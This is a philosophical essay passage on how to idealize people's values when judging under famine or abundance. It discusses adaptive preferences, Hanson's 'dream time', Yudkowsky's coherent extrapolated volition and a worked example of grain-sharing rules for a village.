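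Full information is the most promising candidate for a procedure that is best for everyone. But Carlsmith argues that a being who knew everything would be so unlike us that we might not understand or trust what it wanted. Full information also leaves conflicts between values unresolved. If a person can't decide from what he knows now whether to put his child or his honour first, more facts may not help.

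Carlsmith also asks what full information should include. He imagines a novel that contains no false statements but turns most of its readers into egoists. An altruist who learns that it would change her too has to decide whether her ideal self should read it. Starvation may be like that novel. If only those who have starved really understand it, and starving makes them stop caring about strangers, then an advisor can't gain that understanding without changing in the same way. People could disagree about whether this change is a distortion or part of what the advisor learned, and no further fact about hunger would settle it.

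Using the procedure a person actually favours also has drawbacks. He may favour several incompatible procedures, or one he would reject if he thought about it more. The conflict could be severe for someone whose circumstances have changed. A farmer may say in a good year that people should ignore what he wants when he is starving, and say during a famine that well-fed people don't understand what they are judging.

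The third way is circular, since we can't find out what an idealized person would favour until we have chosen how to idealize him. We could require only that the idealized person approve of the procedure that produced him, but Carlsmith thinks this requirement is far too easy to meet. A man brainwashed into caring only about paperclips might well approve of the brainwashing. Likewise, a secure advisor and one hardened by famine could each approve of consulting people who have lived in conditions like their own.

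Carlsmith thinks that different procedures may still lead to many of the same conclusions. If the starving man's possible advisors all tell him to ask about relief grain, it hardly matters which of them he consults. But if they disagree about the porridge, Carlsmith's view implies that he has to decide, while hungry, which of them to trust.

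## Which background conditions should an idealization hold fixed, and which should it vary?

To work out what a starving man would want under better conditions, we have to choose the circumstances we imagine him in, such as whether he is fed, whether he is among friends, and whether he expects his neighbours to keep their word. These are his background conditions, as distinct from what he knows.

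The person who judges can be in a different situation from the person who acts. A well-fed woman can think about what she ought to do in a famine, and Railton's ideal advisor can advise a hungry man without being hungry. So we can imagine a well-fed judge while holding the village's grain shortage fixed. But we still need a reason to trust the fed judge more than the hungry one.

### Adaptive preferences

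The usual reason is that deprivation distorts what people want. In the fable, a fox that can't reach some grapes decides they are sour. In *Sour grapes* (2016), a chapter first published in 1983, the philosopher Jon Elster asks whether the fox loses anything by going without them. A utilitarian who counts only satisfied wants would have to say no, since the fox doesn't want the grapes. But it stopped wanting them only because it couldn't have them. Elster uses the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people form by adjusting their wants to what is possible.

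Elster begins with La Fontaine's version of the fable of the fox and the grapes, in which the fox is almost dying of hunger. La Fontaine ends by asking whether the fox didn't do better than complain, and perhaps it did. A starving woman who stops longing for meat suffers less, and she isn't mistaken about anything if she still thinks meat is good food. Bruckner's *In defense of adaptive preferences* argues that many preferences other philosophers have dismissed as sour grapes are fully rational and worth pursuing.

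Nussbaum (2001), in *Adaptive preferences and women's options*, argues that some existing preferences are bad bases for social policy, including some that women have about their own lives. Elsewhere she describes malnourished women in the Indian state of Andhra Pradesh who apparently felt no anger about their condition until a government programme reached them. Nussbaum starts instead from a list of things that everyone should be able to do and be, whether or not they now want to. To limit the paternalism in this, she asks governments to make these things possible for people, not compulsory.

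The philosopher Serene Khader, in her 2011 book *Adaptive Preferences and Empowerment*, gives a narrower definition. A preference is suspect if it conflicts with a person's basic flourishing, she formed it in conditions bad for flourishing, and she would probably give it up after thinking about it and living in better conditions. Khader warns against assuming that deprived people have lost the ability to judge for themselves. A woman who eats last may value her health as much as anyone but depend on relatives who would turn against her if she asked for more food.

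Nussbaum and Khader can call a preference distorted because they already have a view about what is good for people. A theory that defines a person's good by her idealized desires can't start from such a view without being circular. It could still use the last part of Khader's definition, which is about whether people give up a preference after living in better conditions. Some Leningraders seem to have done this, since they felt guilty once they had food. But survivors always make this judgment after the famine, so the test favors the values people hold when they are fed. A fairer test would also check whether people who had just gone hungry now rejected what they believed when they were full.

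### Can comfort distort values too?

The economist Robin Hanson thinks plenty is the unusual condition. In *This is the Dream Time*, he argues that people today hold more false beliefs and unadaptive values than people in any other era, because they are rich enough to survive their mistakes. He also suggests that humans evolved to spend more on charity and morals in good times, since allies and a good reputation are among the few things that last until bad times.

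Hanson doesn't expect today's prosperity to last. If income doubled every century for a million years, it would grow by a factor of about 10<sup>3000</sup>, but the galaxy has only about 10<sup>70</sup> atoms. He also expects groups that have many children to outgrow the rest until most people live near subsistence again. Those descendants would see this era's values as a brief exception. He allows that strong central controls on population could prevent this, and one reader objected that whoever is in charge would probably impose them.

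In *Staying Like Foragers*, Hanson argues that wealth, health and peace have let people return to the egalitarian values of ancient foraging bands. He asked three language models to list cultural changes in the West and classify them. Of the changes they could classify, 89% of those since 1926 were towards forager values, compared with 37% of those between 1400 and 1726. This is weak evidence, because the same models chose the changes and scored them. In *Dreamtime Drift*, looking back after fifteen years, Hanson writes that he let the issue of delusions distract him and hadn't thought enough about how painful a return to adaptive behaviour might be.

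Even if Hanson's forecast is right, it doesn't show that values formed in plenty are mistaken. A value can reduce the number of someone's descendants and still be worth having. His account of charity also fits famine poorly, since in the anthropologists' model people share more than usual when a shortage begins, and the Ik say they share more in the hungry season. But he gives a good reason not to treat comfortable people's values as simply what humans want once nothing interferes, because comfort may be shaping those values too.

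Secure people can misjudge hungry people. Someone who has never had to choose between two children may condemn a mother who did. Secure people can also be too cynical, like the Germans who greatly underestimated how much hungry people would give away.

### The conditions one by one

We have good reason to imagine the judge fed and rested, because few people would choose to make an important decision in the state the Minnesota volunteers were in. A judge who has just eaten may not appreciate how much a bowl of porridge matters to someone who is starving, but we can try to correct that without starving her. We probably don't need to correct for a missed meal, since missing one made almost no difference to what people gave away in the German studies.

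Coercion is also easy to exclude. If a farmer praises hoarding while an armed hoarder stands over him, we learn nothing about his values. It is harder to decide whether to exclude fear, because fear is sometimes accurate. Fear of famine leads people to build granaries and may keep them from eating their seed grain. We have reason to correct fear that exaggerates the danger, but a judge who can't fear hunger may not take it seriously enough.

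Everyone has reason to want to know how much grain is in the store, but people in a famine don't know when help will come. A judge who knows that relief will arrive on Friday will tell a household to give away whatever it doesn't need before then. A household without that knowledge needs a rule it can follow anyway. So the judge should choose a rule for people as uncertain as the villagers are, even if she knows more herself.

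It is less clear whether the judge should trust others to comply. Distrust alone can stop people from sharing, as in the stag hunt that Townsend and colleagues used to explain the Ik. Imagining people who trust one another can show us which arrangement they would prefer, but someone who follows that arrangement alone may give away her grain and get nothing back. Trust may also affect what seems wrong to people. In the model that Alfonsi and colleagues used for Kenya, lying feels less shameful to people who think others are lying.

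Material abundance lets people help others without giving up much, so it may show whether they care about others at all, but not whom they would feed with the last sack of grain. People who had always lived in the plenty that Hume imagined might have no considered view about how to divide scarce bread.

An idealization may also need to correct a person's upbringing and company, since a child whose parents lie to her and isolate her has little chance to learn what she cares about. But no upbringing is neutral. Children who lived through war in Georgia and Sierra Leone later shared more equally within their own group, and it isn't obvious whether an idealization should keep that generosity or remove it along with the war. If we change enough of someone's childhood, we may end up with a different person's values.

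It is hard to say how much memory of hardship is favourable. A survivor knows what hunger is like, but she may have become more suspicious or want to justify what she did. Someone who has never gone hungry has no such actions to justify, but knows less about hunger.

An idealization can reasonably hold a condition fixed if people with and without it would agree that it leads to mistakes. Coercion, exhaustion and false beliefs about how much food is left mostly qualify. For example, a hungry man who finds that he has miscounted his sacks of food will usually want to reconsider. Abundance, upbringing and memory of hardship don't qualify, because people who differ in them may each think the others are missing something. For these conditions, and for trust, it is safer to try several settings and see whether the answer changes.

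### Coherent extrapolated volition

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed a way to idealize everyone's values together. A very capable AI, he suggested, should aim to do what humanity would want if people "knew more, thought faster, were more the people we wished we were" and "had grown up farther together". The AI would have to work out what people's values would become under these conditions, a process he called extrapolation.

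Knowing more resembles the full information that other theories of idealization require. Thinking faster also includes thinking better, such as finding a much easier plan after another week of thought.

The next condition is character. In Yudkowsky's example, Fred wants to kill Steve because he hates him, but says it's because Steve is dangerous. Fred also believes that nobody should kill out of hatred. Yudkowsky would work out what Fred would want if he hated Steve less, and would not count the killing as something Fred wants. This method would also remove the hatred that some Leningraders felt for the starving if they wished they didn't feel it, but not if they thought it was justified.

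The requirement that people "had grown up farther together" does the most to fix background conditions. Yudkowsky explains that the AI should predict how people would influence one another, including the social forces that make them kinder, rather than what each person would become alone in a padded cell. People would start from who they are now, and he suggests considering what someone would think after growing up for another fifty years.

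He doesn't say what those fifty years would be like, and people might end up with different values depending on whether they spent them in plenty, ordinary poverty or repeated famines. The AI could also ignore some social influences, such as the most appealing trashy television. It would then need a way to decide which influences to include, because it wouldn't simply be predicting the real future.

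Yudkowsky argues that people's own wishes should decide how the AI extrapolates them. To avoid circularity, he starts with people as they are. The AI first asks what they would mean by wisdom if they knew more and thought faster, then asks those wiser people the same question, and so on. He accepts that different starting definitions might lead to different final ones, as long as each leads to a good place to live. But, as with Railton's advisor, a process that begins during a famine could reach a different result from one that begins after it.

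Arbital's *Extrapolated volition (normative moral theory)*, a later account, makes the choice of starting point even more important. It holds that a pill that makes someone want to murder children can't make murder right, because what is right for her depends on extrapolating her mind as it was before she took the pill. A woman in a good year could treat starvation like the pill and ignore what it would make her want. But if we start from her mind during the famine, food takes the place of the pill. The two versions of her might still reach the same conclusions after learning more and hearing more arguments, but nothing guarantees it. Arbital separates valid arguments from things that merely change people's minds, such as spinning patterns that hack the brain, and neither hunger nor food is an argument.

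Arbital's *Coherent extrapolated volition (alignment target)* briefly summarizes the target as what people would want if they knew everything the AI knew, could consider all the arguments, and had perfect self-knowledge and better self-control. This summary omits the condition of growing up together. The conditions it does include all concern the mind, so it leaves people's surroundings unspecified. The article also describes the proposal as much too difficult for anyone's first attempt at such an AI.

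The AI would act only where people's extrapolated wishes were coherent, meaning that they strongly agreed. Yudkowsky wouldn't settle this by majority vote, because a clear, strong wish held by 10% of people might outweigh a confused, weak one held by 60%. The AI would also need less agreement to prevent something than to bring it about. In Arbital's example, people agree that they don't want an AI to kill them but disagree about pizza toppings, so the AI should protect them and leave the choice of toppings alone. It could still give pizza to people who are starving. A disagreement about who gets the last of the grain is worse, because someone will die if the AI doesn't intervene.

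Yudkowsky also considers that only 20% of people might care about being nice, even after extrapolation. The rest could then approve rules that allow terrible cruelty, as long as they weren't the victims. He refuses to adjust the process to rule this out, because the programmers would then be deciding for humanity. He would let the programmers switch the AI off, and perhaps let a trusted judge look at the result first. If hunger or war can change how much people care about others, the share who care about being nice may depend on when someone starts the AI.

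### Would people in abundance agree?

People might agree more if they no longer had to compete for food. In Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), Fin Moorhouse and William MacAskill examine this hope for a future in which advanced AI has made people millions of times richer. The argument for optimism is that people soon run out of things they want for themselves but can always find more good to do for others, so even someone who cares only a little about others would give away most of a large enough fortune.

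For example, suppose a woman with wealth Y spends c on herself and gives away the rest, and chooses c to make this as large as possible:

ln(c) + 0.01 · (Y − c)

Suppose someone who keeps c units for herself values one more at 1/c, and values a unit for others at 0.01. She therefore keeps the first 100 units and gives away the rest, which means she gives nothing if she has 50 units and 900 if she has 1,000. Her values are the same in both cases, so her generosity when she is rich doesn't mean that she would share in a famine.

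Moorhouse and MacAskill think abundance would probably make people more altruistic overall, but they doubt that most resources would go to altruistic ends. Some selfish wants also have no limit. People might want thousands more years of bliss, thousands of happy copies of themselves, or bigger monuments than their rivals. Moorhouse and MacAskill estimate that billionaires give away only about 6% of what their wealth could earn in a year. Some may plan to give more later, so this is weak evidence, but it doesn't suggest that wealth alone makes people generous.

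Moorhouse and MacAskill also doubt that people would come to agree about what is good. People agree about health and wealth partly because these help with almost any goal, and they may disagree more once they have plenty of both. Moorhouse and MacAskill compare moral reflection to two people walking from the same spot in slightly different directions, who are still close after ten metres but may be far apart after a hundred miles. Today's shared liberal values may also have developed because they suited industrial economies, in which case they might not survive a world where nobody needs to work.

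However, the paper is about a very demanding kind of agreement. It argues that only a narrow range of futures would achieve most of the possible value, so even small disagreements could lose much of it. Villagers who only want to keep each other alive need much less agreement.

They are more hopeful about compromise. If one group wanted a pleasant ordinary life and another wanted as much happiness as possible, the first could have the Milky Way and the second could have every other galaxy within reach. Each would get nearly everything it wanted without changing its mind. But this works only because there is so much to divide, whereas in a famine two households can't both survive on enough food for one.

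### A rule for sharing grain

Suppose a village has ten households of equal size, and each needs 10 sacks of grain to survive until the next harvest. In a moderate shortage, six households have 14 sacks each and four have only 4 each, so the village has exactly the 100 sacks it needs. In a severe shortage, six households have 10 sacks each and four have 4 each. The village has 76 sacks, enough for seven households at most.

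| Rule | Households that survive a moderate shortage | Households that survive a severe shortage |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Everyone keeps their own grain | 6 | 6 |
| Households give away anything above ten sacks | 10 | 6 |
| The village divides all grain equally | 10 | 0 |
| The village pools all grain and, if there isn't enough, draws lots for full rations | 10 | 7 |

People who are already starving might disagree depending on how much grain they have left. A household with ten sacks has reason to want everyone to keep their own grain. One with four would probably prefer the lottery, which gives it a 70% chance of living instead of none. But some of the poorest may ask for nothing because they no longer expect help, and a researcher could mistake their silence for agreement that everyone should keep their own grain.

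Secure people with no memory of famine might like equal division, which sounds fair and works well in a moderate shortage. They would presumably drop it when they learned that everyone starves under it in a severe shortage. They might then choose a lottery for the food without appreciating what it means for parents to give up food that would have kept their children alive. Or they might reject the lottery because they assume that starving people never keep agreements.

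People who are now secure but have survived a famine would know more about both problems. Some might want strict rules about sharing because neighbours had saved them, while others might trust only their own stored food. They would also be an unrepresentative group. If everyone kept their own grain in the last severe shortage, all the survivors come from households that had ten sacks, so the group excludes anyone from the other four who might have objected.

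Finally, we can imagine people who know these numbers but not which household they will belong to. If they care only about surviving, and have an equal chance of being in any household, they should choose the lottery, because it raises their chance of surviving a severe shortage from 60% to 70%. But this assumes that everyone hands over their grain. If each of the six better-off households hides three sacks, the pool shrinks to 58 sacks and feeds only five households, fewer than if everyone had kept their own grain. People who expected this would do better to require households to give away only what they have above ten sacks. Others might think it wrong to take a family's last food even to save more lives, and not knowing which family they will belong to doesn't show that they are mistaken.

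### Four ways to choose the rule

The simplest procedure is to ask what people would choose in one favourable setting, where they are fed, calm, well informed and sure that others will comply. They would probably choose the lottery. This gives the village one clear answer, which hunger can't have distorted. But following it could lead to deaths in a real village where people hide grain. If each of the six better-off households hides two sacks, the lottery saves no more households than no sharing would. We could instead imagine people who trust one another less, but then the answer depends on how much distrust we assume.

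Another procedure gives people advice suited to their own circumstances, as Railton's advisor does. In a severe shortage, the advisor of a household with ten sacks might tell it to guard them, while the advisor of a household with four might tell it to get more however it can. Each advisor may be right about what is best for its household, but the villagers would end up fighting instead of agreeing on a rule. Railton's equal weighting of everyone's interests in moral questions could favour the lottery, but then the weighting would settle the question rather than the advice to each household.

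A more cautious procedure accepts only what people would endorse in many different settings. People in most of these settings might agree that a household with 14 sacks should give up four while its neighbours starve, although a frightened family may want to keep some in case the next harvest fails too. They probably wouldn't agree on a rule for the severe shortage. If the village then adopts none, people will keep what they have and four households will die, as they would under the first rule in the table.

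The village could let people from different settings bargain instead of requiring them all to agree. As in crazy88's parliament, somebody would have to allot the seats, and the result would depend on what happens if the members fail to reach a deal. Arbital warns against a version in which, if there is no deal, one member chosen at random decides everything. A small minority who strongly wanted to hurt the others could then demand huge concessions for agreeing not to. If we treated a person's life as a parliament of past and future selves, the selves from a few months of starvation and hatred could demand similar concessions from the rest.

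The villagers could also choose a rule in a good year and bind themselves to it. They would have time to fill a common store, as some Hausa villages once did with a grain tithe. A household that accepts the lottery before knowing how its harvest will turn out has less reason to complain if it loses. But households usually know something about their chances. A family with poor land expects to need help, and one with good land may refuse to join. We could ask them to choose as if they didn't know whose land was whose, but that agreement would be imaginary, so no household would have promised to keep it.

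Even a farmer who really agreed to the lottery in a good year may say during the famine that he didn't understand what he was agreeing to, and if he had never been hungry, he may be right. The villagers could reduce this risk by consulting survivors of earlier famines before they decide, and by choosing a rule they are likely to keep when they are hungry. A rule that each family gives away only what it has above ten sacks saves one household fewer than a lottery that everyone obeys, but it never requires a family to give up food it needs to live.
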